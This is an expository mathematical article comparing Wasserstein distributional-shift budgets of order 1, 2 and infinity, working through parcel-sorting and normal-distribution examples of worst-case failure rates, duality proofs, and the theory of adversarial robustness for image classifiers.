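# Wasserstein budgets of order 1, 2 and infinity: which adversary each describes and the worst-case failure rate it gives

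## What a Wasserstein budget allows

A Wasserstein distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The distributions are usually pictured as piles of earth, and the distance is the least effort needed to reshape one pile into the other. Gaspard Monge posed the underlying problem in 1781, and Leonid Kantorovich gave it its modern form in 1942. Panaretos and Zemel (2018), in *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances*, trace the name to a 1970 article by Roland Dobrushin, who referred to earlier work by Wasserstein.

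A test measures the failure rate on a sample of inputs, but the inputs a system meets in use may differ because customers change their habits, an attacker interferes, or the sample was unrepresentative. A Wasserstein budget caps the Wasserstein distance between the tested distribution of inputs and the new one. The highest failure rate possible under the cap depends on the cap's size and its order, which determines how much a few long moves count relative to many short ones. Of the common orders, 1, 2 and infinity, order 1 allows the highest failure rate when the caps are equal. That ranking can reverse if each cap is instead just large enough to admit the same real change in the inputs.

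### Parcels on a sorting line

Suppose a sorting machine jams on any parcel 60 cm or longer. Its owner records the length of every parcel during a trial month. The distribution of these lengths is the nominal distribution, P, and the set of lengths that jam the machine is the failure set, A. The failure rate under a distribution is the probability that a length drawn from it lies in A. If 2 in 1,000 of the trial parcels were 60 cm or longer, the failure rate under P is 0.2%. A new mix of parcels can change the failure rate but not the failure set, which depends only on the machine.

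Each parcel also has a distance to failure, D, which is the distance from its length to the nearest length in the failure set. D is 15 cm for a 45 cm parcel, 0.5 cm for a 59.5 cm parcel, and zero for a 72 cm parcel, which already jams the machine. Finding D takes only a subtraction when the input is a single length, but it can be much harder in other problems. For an image classifier, the failure set is the images it mislabels, and Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* that the exact distance from an image to that set can be difficult to compute when the classifier is nonlinear.

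### Couplings and the three distances

Let Q be the distribution of parcel lengths a year later. A coupling of P and Q is a joint distribution of two lengths, x and y, in which x alone follows P and y alone follows Q. It describes how much probability moves from each length x to each length y. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) describes a coupling as an instruction for moving sand from one pile to another, which may split the sand at one spot among several destinations. A coupling always exists, because pairing the two sets of parcels at random gives one. Random pairing usually moves lengths farther than necessary, because it matches some short parcels with long ones and some long parcels with short ones.

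Every coupling comes with a collection of distances moved, and the order p fixes how to boil that collection down to one number. Raise each distance to the power p, take the average, then take the p-th root. The Wasserstein distance of order p is the smallest number that any coupling achieves:

W_p(P, Q) = minimum over couplings of (average of d(x, y)^p)^(1/p)

Here d(x, y) is the distance between two inputs, which for parcels is the difference in length. W1 is the smallest possible average move, and W2 is the smallest possible root-mean-square move. The root at the end converts the result back to centimetres.

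At order infinity, W-infinity is the smallest possible value, over all transport plans, of the longest move rather than of an average over moves, ignoring moves with probability zero. *On the computation of the infinity Wasserstein distance* (Auricchio, Loli and Veneroni, 2025) describes it as the "minimal longest transportation" that a plan can accomplish. It is also the limit of W_p as p grows without bound.

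### Two shifts

Two changes in parcel length show how the orders differ. In the padding shift, a new packing material makes every parcel 0.1 cm longer. In the box shift, the senders of the longest 1% of parcels adopt a box that adds 10 cm, and the other parcels don't change.

| Change | W1 | W2 | W-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding shift: every parcel moves by 0.1 cm | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Box shift: the longest 1% move by 10 cm | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

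The padding shift moves every point by the same distance, so its average, root-mean-square and largest moves all equal that distance. For the box shift, the average move is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, the root-mean-square move is √(0.01 × 100) = 1, and the largest move is 10.

These sums pair each parcel with its own later self, but the Wasserstein distance is defined by the best coupling, so we need to check that no other pairing gives a smaller distance. For the padding shift, a lemma in *Almost-Bayesian Quadratic Persuasion (Extended Version)* (2022) shows that W_p is never smaller than the distance between the two means, and equals it when one distribution is a translation of the other. The mean length rises by exactly 0.1 cm, so no pairing can give a smaller distance than that. For the box shift, Panaretos and Zemel give a formula for inputs on a line, which amounts to pairing the shortest parcel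 before the shift with the shortest after it, the next with the next, and so on. The parcels that grew were already the longest, so this pairing matches every parcel with itself.

Wasserstein distances depend only on the starting and final distributions, so they can be smaller than the actual changes suggest. If 100 parcels have lengths of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100 cm, and only the 40 cm parcel grows, to 50 cm, then 1% of the parcels have moved 10 cm, as in the box shift. But a coupling can reach the same final distribution with ten moves of 1 cm each, from 40 to 41, 41 to 42 and so on up to 50. W1 is still 0.1, but W2 falls from 1 to about 0.32 and W-infinity falls from 10 to 1. If half of all parcels grow from 40 to 40.1 cm while the other half shrink from 40.1 to 40 cm, all three distances are zero because the distribution is unchanged, even though every parcel has moved.

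A Wasserstein distance compares two distributions and ignores what happened to any particular input. The actual change to the inputs is one coupling among many, so it gives an upper bound on the distance. Blanchet and Murthy (2016) use this in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, where a modeller can bound the size of the budget with any good coupling, without finding the best one.

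The box shift is an example of a general rule. If the best coupling moves a fraction f of the inputs by a distance m and leaves the rest alone, then W_p is m times f^(1/p). As p grows, f^(1/p) approaches 1, so W_p approaches m however small f is. When 1% of parcels move by 10 cm, W_10 is already about 6.3 cm. If only the longest parcel in a million grew by 10 cm, W_1 would be 0.00001 cm and W_2 would be 0.01 cm, but W-infinity would still be 10 cm.

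### Why the balls nest

The box shift has W1 below W2 and W2 below W-infinity, and no pair of distributions reverses that order. If d is the distance moved under a given coupling, the variance of d is the average of d² minus the square of the average of d. Variance cannot be negative, so the average move is at most the root-mean-square move. The root-mean-square move is in turn at most the largest move.

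That holds within one coupling, but the best coupling can differ from one distance to another. W2 is the smallest root-mean-square move over all couplings, and the coupling that achieves it has an average move no larger than W2. W1 is the smallest average move over all couplings, so W1 is also at most W2. The same argument, starting from the coupling whose longest move is shortest, shows that W2 is at most W-infinity. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann prove the inequality for every pair of orders with Jensen's inequality, of which the variance argument is the simplest case.

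The budget is a radius δ, the largest Wasserstein distance from P that the shifted distribution may have. The distributions within that radius form a ball around P. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2019) interprets the radius as the largest error in the nominal distribution that a decision-maker wants protection against. At δ = 0, the ball contains only P.

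A larger distance gives a smaller ball, because fewer distributions fall within the radius. At any given radius, the W-infinity ball therefore lies inside the W2 ball, which lies inside the W1 ball. With δ = 0.1 cm, all three balls contain the padding shift, but only the W1 ball contains the box shift. Order 1 gives the highest worst-case failure rate at a given radius because its adversary can choose any distribution in the other two balls, as well as some that are in neither.

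This ranking depends on the radii being equal, and there is often no reason for them to be. Protecting against the box shift requires a radius of 0.1 under W1, 1 under W2 and 10 under W-infinity. Balls with these radii do not nest. The W-infinity ball contains the distribution in which every parcel is 10 cm longer, which is at a W1 distance of 10, a hundred times the radius of the W1 ball. The W1 ball contains a distribution outside the W-infinity ball, in which the longest parcel in a thousand grows by a metre. Which of the two balls contains the worse distribution depends on how the parcels' lengths compare with 60 cm.

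### Per-input and pooled budgets

The orders also differ in whether one input can use an allowance that another leaves unused. Under W-infinity it cannot, because some coupling must keep every move within δ (strictly, within any margin above δ, however small). Le and colleagues note that this per-input budget matches the standard way of testing classifiers against attack, in which each image may change by at most a fixed amount.

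Under W1 and W2 the budget is pooled. The limit applies to an average over all inputs, so a coupling can move some inputs further than others. Suppose the radius is 0.1 cm and an adversary uses the whole budget on the longest 1% of parcels. Each of these parcels can grow by 10 cm under W1, by 1 cm under W2, and by 0.1 cm under W-infinity, which is the same limit as if the adversary had moved every parcel. If the adversary targets only the longest 0.01% of parcels, the limit rises to 10 metres under W1 and 10 cm under W2, but stays at 0.1 cm under W-infinity.

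W1 and W2 budgets are both pooled across all parcels, but W2 counts long moves more heavily. Under W1, moving one parcel by 10 cm uses as much of the budget as moving a hundred parcels by 0.1 cm each. W2 squares each distance, so the one long move uses 100 units and the hundred short moves use 1 unit in total. A W2 adversary can still concentrate its budget on a few long moves, but this uses the budget much faster than many short moves covering the same total distance.

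Bai, He and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*. They call the order-infinity threat "pointwise" and the order-2 threat "distributional". Their distributional attacker leaves images that the network already misclassifies unchanged and uses the budget on images it still classifies correctly.

The adversary need not be a real person with a plan. Parcels may change because fashions in packaging change, without anyone deciding how to use the budget. The budget then only defines which new distributions the analysis has to cover, and the adversary is a way to find the worst of them.

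### The metric between inputs

Everything so far depends on d, the distance between two inputs, which someone has to choose. For parcel lengths the choice is easy, although a radius of 0.1 still means nothing without a unit. If the machine also jams on heavy parcels, d has to combine centimetres with kilograms, so someone must decide how many kilograms count as much as one centimetre. Changing that number changes almost every parcel's distance to failure, and therefore every Wasserstein ball and every worst-case failure rate.

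The choice of d can change which of two alterations to an image counts as larger. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 1. Changing all of them by 8/255, about 0.03, is barely visible. This moves the photograph by 0.03 if d is the largest change in any one number, but by about 1.74 if d is the Euclidean distance. Changing a single number from 0 to 1 moves the photograph by 1 under both metrics.

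A metric can also rule out some moves. Le et al. and Bai et al. set the distance between two examples with different labels to infinity. An adversary with a finite budget then cannot turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog and have the classifier's answer "dog" counted as a mistake.

The reason to use a Wasserstein distance is that it depends on the metric. Other common measures, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence or total variation distance (the smallest fraction of inputs that one must replace), ignore how far apart two inputs are. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, give an example in which they summarize images by how many pixels have each of 256 shades of grey. They compare an observed photograph, which has lost some contrast, with the true photograph and with a version so dark that little detail survives.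 The true photograph is further from the observed one (5.05) than the dark one is (2.33) under the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities of the two distributions one shade at a time. Any Kullback–Leibler ball around the observed photograph that is large enough to include the true one therefore also includes the dark one. Under W1, the true photograph is closer (30.7) than the dark one (84.0), because losing contrast moves each pixel only a little way along the scale of greys.

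### Two meanings of "Wasserstein attack"

The choice of d also causes confusion in the literature. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, attack image classifiers under a Wasserstein limit, but the mass they move is the pixel brightness within a single image. The distance between two images is the cost of moving that mass from pixel to pixel. Sliding a whole picture one pixel to the right is then a small change, although it can turn individual pixels from black to white. Turning every pixel slightly greyer can be a large change, since mass may have to travel halfway across the image. With a radius of 0.1, which equals moving 10% of an image's mass by one pixel, their attack cut the accuracy of a standard classifier of small photographs from 94.7% to 3%.

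In that attack the Wasserstein distance is d, the metric between inputs, and does not determine how a budget is shared among them. Each image has its own limit of 0.1, and unused allowance cannot be transferred between images, so at the level of distributions this is a per-input budget, a W-infinity ball whose underlying metric is also a Wasserstein distance. Wong and colleagues contrast their attack with 2018 work by Sinha and co-authors, which uses the distance to perturb the data distribution. Like Sinha's work, the "Wasserstein distributional attacks" of Le and colleagues concern the distribution of inputs. The limit applies to that distribution, and its order determines whether the attacker may move a few images a long way. An analyst could use both ideas at once, with a pixel-moving distance between images and a W1 or W2 budget over the whole collection.

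## A one-in-a-million failure under each budget

The failure set A is fixed, so the adversary can raise the failure rate only by moving inputs into A from outside. It should move each input exactly D, the input's distance to failure, because a longer move uses more of the budget without causing more failures. This holds under every order. To choose which inputs to move, the adversary needs only the distribution of D.

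### One limit for every parcel

Under W-infinity, an input can end up in A only if D is at most δ, and the adversary can move every such input there. The worst-case failure rate is therefore

P(D ≤ δ)

For the sorting machine with δ = 0.1 cm, this is the share of trial parcels that were at least 59.9 cm long.

Strassen's theorem, a classical result on couplings, gives the converse, and *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (2022) applies it to W-infinity. If the probability of each closed set under Q is no greater than the probability under P of lying within δ of that set, then Q is in the W-infinity ball.

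The fuller version of the theorem in *A definition of qualitative robustness for general point estimators, and examples* (2014) allows a fraction α of the inputs to exceed the limit by any amount. The failure rate is then at most P(D ≤ δ) + α. For example, if one input in a thousand may exceed the limit, the bound rises by 0.1 percentage points.

### A shared limit for a thousand parcels

Suppose the trial month had 1,000 parcels, two of them 60 cm or longer. The next longest were 59, 58, 57 cm and so on, one at each length. A W1 radius of 0.1 cm then allows 100 cm of movement in total.

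Moving the 59 cm parcel into the failure set uses 1 cm of the budget, moving the 58 cm parcel uses 2 cm, and so on. To cause as many failures as possible, the adversary starts with the parcels closest to failing. The first 13 use 91 cm. The 14th needs 14 cm, but only 9 cm are left, so the adversary moves 9/14 of its probability. Including the two parcels that already failed, the equivalent of 15.64 parcels in 1,000 now jam the machine.

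Under W2, the average squared move may be at most 0.01, so the squared moves may total at most 10. Moving the 59 cm parcel uses 1 of that total, and moving the 58 cm parcel uses 4. Moving the 57 cm parcel would take 9, but only 5 is left, so the adversary moves 5/9 of it.

| Budget, δ = 0.1 cm | Total for 1,000 parcels | Parcels moved | Worst-case failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| W-infinity | 0.1 cm for each parcel | none | 0.20% |
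| W2 | 10 cm² | 2 and 5/9 of a third | 0.46% |
| W1 | 100 cm | 13 and 9/14 of a 14th | 1.56% |

The adversary starts with the 59 cm parcel and works downwards under both W1 and W2. Squaring the distances keeps the parcels in the same order and changes only how soon the budget runs out.

Gao and Kleywegt describe this greedy procedure for any finite sample and show that the adversary never has to split more than one point. *On Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (2022) gives a shortcut for checking whether the worst case stays below a tolerable rate. Under W1, the owner adds up the smallest distances to failure, taking as many parcels as the tolerable rate allows, and divides by the size of the whole sample. The machine passes if the result exceeds the radius. At a tolerable rate of 1.6%, the 16 smallest distances (two of them zero) add up to 105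 cm, which gives 0.105 cm, so the machine passes. At 1.5%, the 15 smallest add up to 91 cm, which gives 0.091 cm, so it fails.

### The reach

When inputs vary continuously, there is no last parcel to split, and the adversary's choice comes down to a single cut-off. The reach, r*, is the largest distance to failure that the adversary finds worth covering. At that distance the moves use up the whole budget:

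average of [D^p if D ≤ r*, otherwise 0] = δ^p

The worst-case failure rate is then

P(D ≤ r*)

The average is over all inputs, including those that don't move. Averaging over only the moved inputs would greatly understate the reach.

Moving the nearest inputs first is clearly sensible, but it takes a proof to show that no cleverer coupling does better. Blanchet and Murthy supply one through duality, a technique that replaces a search over distributions with a search over a single number. Let moving an input from x to y cost d(x, y)^p, so that the average cost may be at most δ^p. Now put a price λ on each unit of cost. For any x and y, and any price that isn't negative,

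[1 if y is in A, otherwise 0] ≤ λ d(x, y)^p + max(0, 1 − λD^p)

where D is the distance to failure from x. If y is outside A, the left side is zero and the right side can't be negative. If y is in A, the move from x to y is at least D long, so the right side is at least λD^p + 1 − λD^p, which is 1.

Next, average both sides over a coupling that respects the budget. The left side becomes the failure rate after the shift, and the average cost on the right is at most δ^p, so

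failure rate ≤ λδ^p + average of max(0, 1 − λD^p)

This holds for every λ, so each λ gives an upper bound on the failure rate. The lowest bound is at λ = 1/r*^p, where 1 − λD^p is positive only for inputs closer to failure than r*. Moving those inputs to failure uses exactly the budget, so the average of the positive part is P(D ≤ r*) − δ^p/r*^p. Adding the bound's other term, λδ^p = δ^p/r*^p, gives P(D ≤ r*). The adversary achieves this rate by moving every input within r* of failure, and no distribution in the ball can have a higher one.

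The order p affects only the adversary's reach. Each new failure is worth 1, and moving an input a distance D to the failure set incurs a penalty of λD^p. Because D^p increases with D for any p, an input is worth moving only when D is below some cut-off. The adversary therefore moves all inputs within that distance to the edge of the failure set and leaves the others alone. The W-infinity adversary does the same, with a reach of δ.

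If the average of D^p over all inputs is no more than δ^p, the budget is large enough to make every input fail, and the worst-case rate is 100%. If many inputs sit at exactly the distance r*, the budget may be enough to move only some of them. Blanchet and Murthy toss a biased coin for each such input, which has the same effect as splitting a parcel. Gao and Kleywegt prove that, under W1 and W2, including or excluding the edge of the failure set leaves the worst-case rate unchanged, so it doesn't matter whether a parcel of exactly 60 cm jams the machine.

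Blanchet and Murthy prove their duality result for many kinds of loss besides a count of failures, and apply it to an insurer's chance of ruin. Gao and Kleywegt independently published a very similar theorem a few days later. *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) gives an elementary proof and extends the result to W-infinity.

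### From one in a million to one in 26

Suppose a system takes a single number as input, and the nominal distribution of that number is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The system fails when the input is 4.753 or more, which happens once in a million times under the nominal distribution. The radius is 0.1 standard deviations.

| Budget, δ = 0.1 | Reach | Inputs moved | Worst-case failure rate |
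|---|---|---|---|
| W-infinity | 0.1 | those above 4.653 | 1.6 in a million |
| W2 | 2.03 | those above 2.72 | 0.33% |
| W1 | 2.99 | those above 1.77 | 3.9% |

The W-infinity figure is the probability that a standard normal input exceeds 4.653. For W1, the largest 3.87% of standard normal inputs are those above 1.766, and their mean is about 2.17. Raising them all to the failure threshold of 4.753 takes an average move of about 2.58, and 3.87% of 2.58 is 0.1, the radius. For W2, the largest 0.326% of inputs have a mean squared distance to failure of about 3.07, and 0.326% of 3.07 is 0.01, the square of the radius.

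The same radius multiplies the failure rate by 1.6 under W-infinity, by about 3,300 under W2 and by about 39,000 under W1. W-infinity is much stricter because it limits how far each input can move, and almost no inputs start within 0.1 of failure. W1 and W2 pool the budget across inputs, so the adversary can leave most inputs in place (96% of them under W1) and use their allowance to move the others farther.

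Under all three budgets, the worst-case distribution is a normal distribution with a gap in its upper tail and a spike at 4.753, where the adversary has put all the probability it took from the gap. The gap starts at 4.653 under W-infinity, 2.72 under W2 and 1.77 under W1.

### Does W1 send inputs far away?

The W1 adversary differs from the W2 adversary mostly in how many inputs it moves. In the normal example, it moves about twelve times as many, while its longest move is only about one and a half times as long. It moves no input further than 2.99, so a typical input, 4.75 from failure, stays where it is. The W1 budget would also allow the adversary to move a few arbitrary inputs a very long way, but it would cause fewer failures that way.

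The summary fits a different kind of problem, where an input deeper in the failure set does more harm. Suppose every parcel is 50 cm long and the machine's owner pays 1 euro for each centimetre above 60. With a W1 radius of 1 cm, the adversary could lengthen 1% of parcels by 100 cm, for an average loss of 0.90 euros per parcel. Lengthening 0.01% of them by 100 metres raises the average loss to 0.999 euros. The loss approaches 1 euro without reaching it as the adversary moves fewer parcels further, so no single distribution is the worst. Gao and Kleywegt give an example of this form, and *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) has another.

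W2 prevents this escape to infinity because long moves use too much of the budget. With the same radius, the adversary can do no better than lengthen 0.25% of parcels by 20 cm, for an average loss of 0.025 euros. The pattern can differ for other losses. For the planning costs in *Comparative Analysis of Two-Stage Distributionally Robust Optimization over 1-Wasserstein and 2-Wasserstein Balls* (2025), the W2 worst case moves all the probability at every data point, not just at those nearest a boundary.

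A failure rate does not depend on how oversized a parcel is. A parcel of 60 cm and a parcel of 100 metres each count as one jam, so the adversary stops at 60 cm.

### How fast the rate rises from zero

The orders differ most, in proportion, when the radius is small. Suppose D has a constant density c near zero, so a fraction c of the inputs lies in each unit of distance just outside the failure set. Under W-infinity, the adversary moves every input within δ of the failure set into it, which adds cδ to the failure rate.

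Under W_p, moving everything within r costs the integral of c·s^p from 0 to r, which is c·r^(p+1)/(p+1). Setting this equal to δ^p gives the reach, and multiplying the reach by c gives the addition to the failure rate:

| Budget | Reach | Added to the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| W-infinity | δ | cδ |
| W2 | (3δ²/c)^(1/3) | (3c²δ²)^(1/3) |
| W1 | (2δ/c)^(1/2) | (2cδ)^(1/2) |

The parcels in the sample of 1,000 had about this pattern, with 0.1% of them in each centimetre below 60. With c = 0.001 and δ = 0.1 cm, the formulas give an increase in the failure rate of 0.01% under W-infinity, 0.31% under W2 and 1.41% under W1. Moving the parcels one at a time gave similar figures of 0.26% under W2 and 1.36% under W1.

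If the radius is a hundred times smaller, 0.001 cm, the worst-case addition under W-infinity is also a hundred times smaller. Under W2 it shrinks only about 22 times, to 0.014%, and under W1 only 10 times, to 0.14%. An owner who hopes to get a reassuring W1 bound by measuring the shift more precisely must therefore reduce the radius a hundredfold for each tenfold reduction in the worst-case addition.

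These formulas assume the density is constant over the reach, which can be far from true when failures are rare. In the normal example, the density is about 5 in a million per unit at the edge of the failure set, but it grows quickly towards the middle of the distribution. The W1 formula gives a reach of 200 and a failure rate of 0.1%, whereas the true figures are 2.99 and 3.9%. The formula is accurate only when the reach is at most a few hundredths, which requires a W1 radius of at most a few billionths.

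A very small pooled budget (W1 or W2) is enough to double the failure rate from one to two in a million. The adversary must push every input that lies within about 0.14 of failure into failing, which takes a W-infinity radius of 0.14, a W2 radius of about 0.00009, or a W1 radius of about 0.00000008.

### When failure is far from every input

At the other extreme, suppose every input lies at the same distance R from failure, with R greater than δ. Under W-infinity, none can fail. Under W_p, moving a fraction q of the inputs to failure uses qR^p of the budget δ^p, so the adversary can make a fraction (δ/R)^p of them fail. With R = 1 and δ = 0.1, that is 10% under W1 and 1% under W2.

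A safety margin wider than the radius therefore gives complete protection under W-infinity, but no margin rules out failure under a pooled budget. A margin ten times as wide cuts the worst-case rate tenfold under W1 and a hundredfold under W2.

Much the same happens with less artificial distributions, because a sufficiently distant failure set is about equally far from nearly all inputs. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation*, Ahn, Chen and Zheng (2026) prove that, for W2 budgets around standard normal inputs, the worst-case rate falls no faster than δ²/r² as the distance r from the mean to the failure set grows. The nominal rate falls much faster. When r doubles from 5 to 10, the probability of an input above r falls from about 3 in 10 million to less than 1 in 10²³, while δ²/r² falls only to a quarter of its value.

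One of their numerical tests has two-dimensional inputs, a wedge-shaped failure set and a W2 radius of 0.001. When the tip of the wedge is at a distance of 2 from the mean, the nominal failure rate is 1.35 in a thousand and the worst-case rate is 2.4 in a thousand, about 1.8 times higher. When the tip is at a distance of 5, the nominal rate is about 8.5 in a billion and the worst-case rate is 3.1 in a million, about 360 times higher.

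*Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (Birghila, Aigner and Engelke, 2021) finds a similar effect under W1 for inputs with heavy tails, where very large values are less rare than under a normal distribution. If failure means exceeding a high level x, the worst-case rate is close to δ/x, however quickly the nominal rate falls. If the nominal rate falls like 1/x⁵, for example, doubling x divides it by 32 but only halves the worst-case rate. Birghila and colleagues call such bounds conservative, and point out that two distributions can be very close in Wasserstein distance and still have tails that decay at very different speeds.

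An engineer might instead ask how high the failure threshold must be to keep the worst-case failure rate at one in a million. Gao and Kleywegt solve this problem for portfolio losses. For standard normal inputs and a radius of 0.1, the threshold has to rise from 4.753 to 4.853 standard deviations under W-infinity, to about 105 under W2, and to about 100,000 under W1. No real design could meet the W1 requirement, so anyone who needs a one-in-a-million guarantee under W1 has to justify a far smaller radius.

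### Fitting the radius to a real shift

The comparisons so far use the same radius for every order, which guarantees that W1 gives the highest worst-case failure rate. If we know what kind of change to expect, we can instead choose each radius to be just large enough to include it.

If the largest 1% of the normal inputs rise by 5, they all exceed 7.3 and fail, so the actual failure rate is 1%. The rule for a fraction f that moves a distance m gives Wasserstein distances of 0.05 under W1, 0.5 under W2 and 5 under W-infinity. With these distances as radii, the worst-case rates are about 2.1% under W1, 3.7% under W2 and 60% under W-infinity, which reverses the earlier ranking.

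W-infinity gives such a high worst-case failure rate because a budget that allows one large move allows the same move for every input. With a limit of 5, the adversary can make every input above −0.247 fail, which is more than half of all inputs.

W1 and W2 give different worst-case failure rates because they weight short moves differently. Both radii allow exactly 1% of inputs to move by 5, but the adversary can instead move inputs that are closer to failure, trading each move of 5 for several shorter ones. One move of 5 uses as much of the budget as two moves of 2.5 under W1, four under W2, and eight at order 3. The W2 budget therefore lets the adversary make more of these short moves than the W1 budget does.

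The reversal doesn't depend on the normal distribution. When the best coupling moves a fraction f by a distance m, fitting the radius makes the average of (D/m)^p over all inputs equal to f, with inputs beyond the reach counted as zero. If the W1 reach is at most m, none of these terms increases as p rises, so the reach must grow or stay the same to keep the average at f. If all inputs are at distance m, W1 and W2 both give a worst-case rate of exactly f, while W-infinity gives 100%.

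For a uniform shift, by contrast, W-infinity gives the tightest bound. If every input rises by 0.1, as in the padding shift, all three fitted radii are 0.1. The worst case under W-infinity is then 1.6 in a million, which is exactly the failure rate the shift produces. W2 and W1 give 0.33% and 3.9%, because their budgets also allow concentrated changes that a uniform shift doesn't make.

The W2 distance also depends on which inputs move. If the 1% that rise by 5 are chosen at random instead of being the largest, the W1 distance is still 0.05 and the W-infinity distance is still 5, but the W2 distance drops to about 0.25. Most of the chosen inputs start near the middle and pass others as they rise, so the best coupling replaces long moves with chains of shorter ones, as it did when the 40 cm parcel grew to 50 cm.

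| Actual shift | Failure rate after the shift | Worst case, W1 | Worst case, W2 | Worst case, W-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every input rises by 0.1 | 1.6 in a million | 3.9% | 0.33% | 1.6 in a million |
| The largest 1% rise by 5 | 1% | 2.1% | 3.7% | 60% |
| A random 1% rise by 5 | 0.6% | 2.1% | 1.3% | 60% |

Each order gives the tightest bound for one of these three shifts. The same radius describes a different threat under each order, so a worst-case rate quoted with a radius of 0.1 means little unless we know what change in the inputs that radius is meant to cover.

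## An attacker who alters every image slightly

The standard robustness test for image classifiers sets a per-input budget. A common version uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, and lets the attacker change each of a photograph's 3,072 colour values by at most 8/255. The distance d between two images is the largest difference in any one value, and the radius δ is 8/255. Frank and Niles-Weed (2022), in *The Consistency of Adversarial Training for Binary Classification*, assume that this attacker knows the classifier and the correct label of every image, and so can look for the most damaging change within the limit.

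Here an input is an image with its correct label, and the failure set contains every such pair that the classifier gets wrong. The attacker can change the image but not the label. Robust accuracy, the usual score, is the share of images that the classifier still gets right whatever the attacker does within the limit. It equals 1 − P(D ≤ δ), where P(D ≤ δ) is the worst-case failure rate.

Papers often call this an "ℓ∞ attack", which is easy to confuse with W-infinity. The ℓ∞ refers to the distance between two images, measured as the largest change in any one pixel value. The infinity in W-infinity means that the limit applies to each image individually. A test that capped the Euclidean distance for each image would not be an ℓ∞ attack, but its budget would still be a W-infinity ball.

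### Image by image, or all at once

In practice, testers attack one image at a time. They look for the worst image within δ of each original and average the results. The W-infinity adversary instead picks a whole new distribution Q. Both approaches give the same number:

average over P of (worst loss within δ of x) = worst, over all Q with W-infinity(P, Q) ≤ δ, of (average loss over Q)

If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, both sides of the equation equal the worst-case failure rate. The equation also holds for other non-negative losses, such as the smoother ones engineers use in training. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) proves it in two steps.

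The right side can't exceed the left. For any Q in the ball, some coupling pairs each x from P with a y from Q at most δ away, ignoring pairs with probability zero. Since y is within δ of x, the loss at y is at most the worst loss within δ of x. Averaging this inequality over all the pairs shows that the average loss over Q is at most the left side.

To show that the left side can't exceed the right, we choose for each x a point m(x) within δ of it whose loss is within a small margin of the worst. We allow a margin because the worst loss may be a limit that no point attains. Moving every x to m(x) gives a new distribution, which is in the ball because no point moves further than δ. Its average loss falls short of the left side by at most the margin. The margin can be as small as we like, so the two sides are equal.

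The second step works because the attacker can choose m(x) for each image independently. Under a pooled budget, the problem splits into a separate problem for each image only after we add a penalty for movement, as in the duality proof for W1 and W2.

### Measurability and the edge of the ball

The proof assumes that the worst loss near x has an average and that the moved inputs form a proper distribution. Both are measurability assumptions, since only measurable sets have probabilities. The usual measurable sets are the Borel sets, which we build from open sets by taking complements and countable unions.

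Pydi and Jog construct a Borel failure set for which the set of inputs within δ of it isn't Borel. They start with a flat square sheet and a Borel set on it whose projection onto one edge isn't Borel; such sets are known to exist. They then bend the sheet into half a cylinder of radius δ, with that edge parallel to the axis. Every point of the sheet is exactly δ from the nearest point on the axis, so an attacker who starts on the axis can reach the failure set only from points in the set's projection onto the axis, which isn't Borel.

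Pydi and Jog repair the definition by using the universally measurable sets, a larger class that includes every set that arises in this way. A selection theorem then guarantees that the attacker's choices m(x) can be made measurable too. *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (Bungert, García Trillos and Murray, 2022) avoids the difficulty by using open balls, so each move must be strictly shorter than δ. The inputs within reach of failure then form a union of open balls, which is always open and therefore Borel. The bent sheet causes no trouble, because no point on the axis is strictly within δ of it.

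The choice between open and closed balls changes the failure rate only if some inputs lie exactly δ from failure. In the sample of 1,000 parcels, one parcel was 59 cm long. With δ = 1 cm, a closed ball lets the attacker lengthen it to 60 cm and jam the machine, so the failure rate is 0.3%. With an open ball, the rate is 0.2%. It also matters whether the failure set includes its boundary. If the machine jammed only on parcels longer than 60 cm, the 59 cm parcel would still have D = 1 cm, but lengthening it by 1 cm would not jam the machine, so P(D ≤ δ) would overstate the failure rate by 0.1 percentage points.

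Pydi and Jog prove that in ordinary Euclidean space the points exactly δ from a set have zero volume, so all these versions agree whenever the inputs have a density. Neural networks also don't produce sets like the bent sheet, because their scores vary continuously with the image. The images on which some wrong label scores at least as high as the right one therefore form a closed set, and so do the images within δ of them. The details matter more for theorists. Pydi and Jog write that neglecting measurability has led to incorrect proofs.

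### Two overlapping classes

So far the classifier has been fixed. A designer who expects an attack can choose a different classifier, and a one-dimensional example shows what the best choice looks like.

Suppose each input is a single number from one of two equally common classes. Both classes are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the low class with mean −2 and the high class with mean 2. Without an attacker, the best classifier labels inputs above 0 "high" and those below 0 "low", and fails on 2.3% of inputs. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) shows that the same threshold stays optimal under attack as long as δ is at most 2, half the distance between the means.

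| Radius δ | Worst-case failure rate of the best classifier |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 6.7% |
| 1 | 15.9% |
| 2 | 50% |

At δ = 0.5, the failures are the low inputs above −0.5 and the high inputs below 0.5. Bungert and colleagues split this rate into the ordinary failure rate, 2.3%, and the share of correctly classified inputs within δ of the boundary, 4.4%. They treat the extra term as a kind of perimeter, so training against this attack amounts to ordinary training plus a penalty on boundaries that pass through regions with many inputs.

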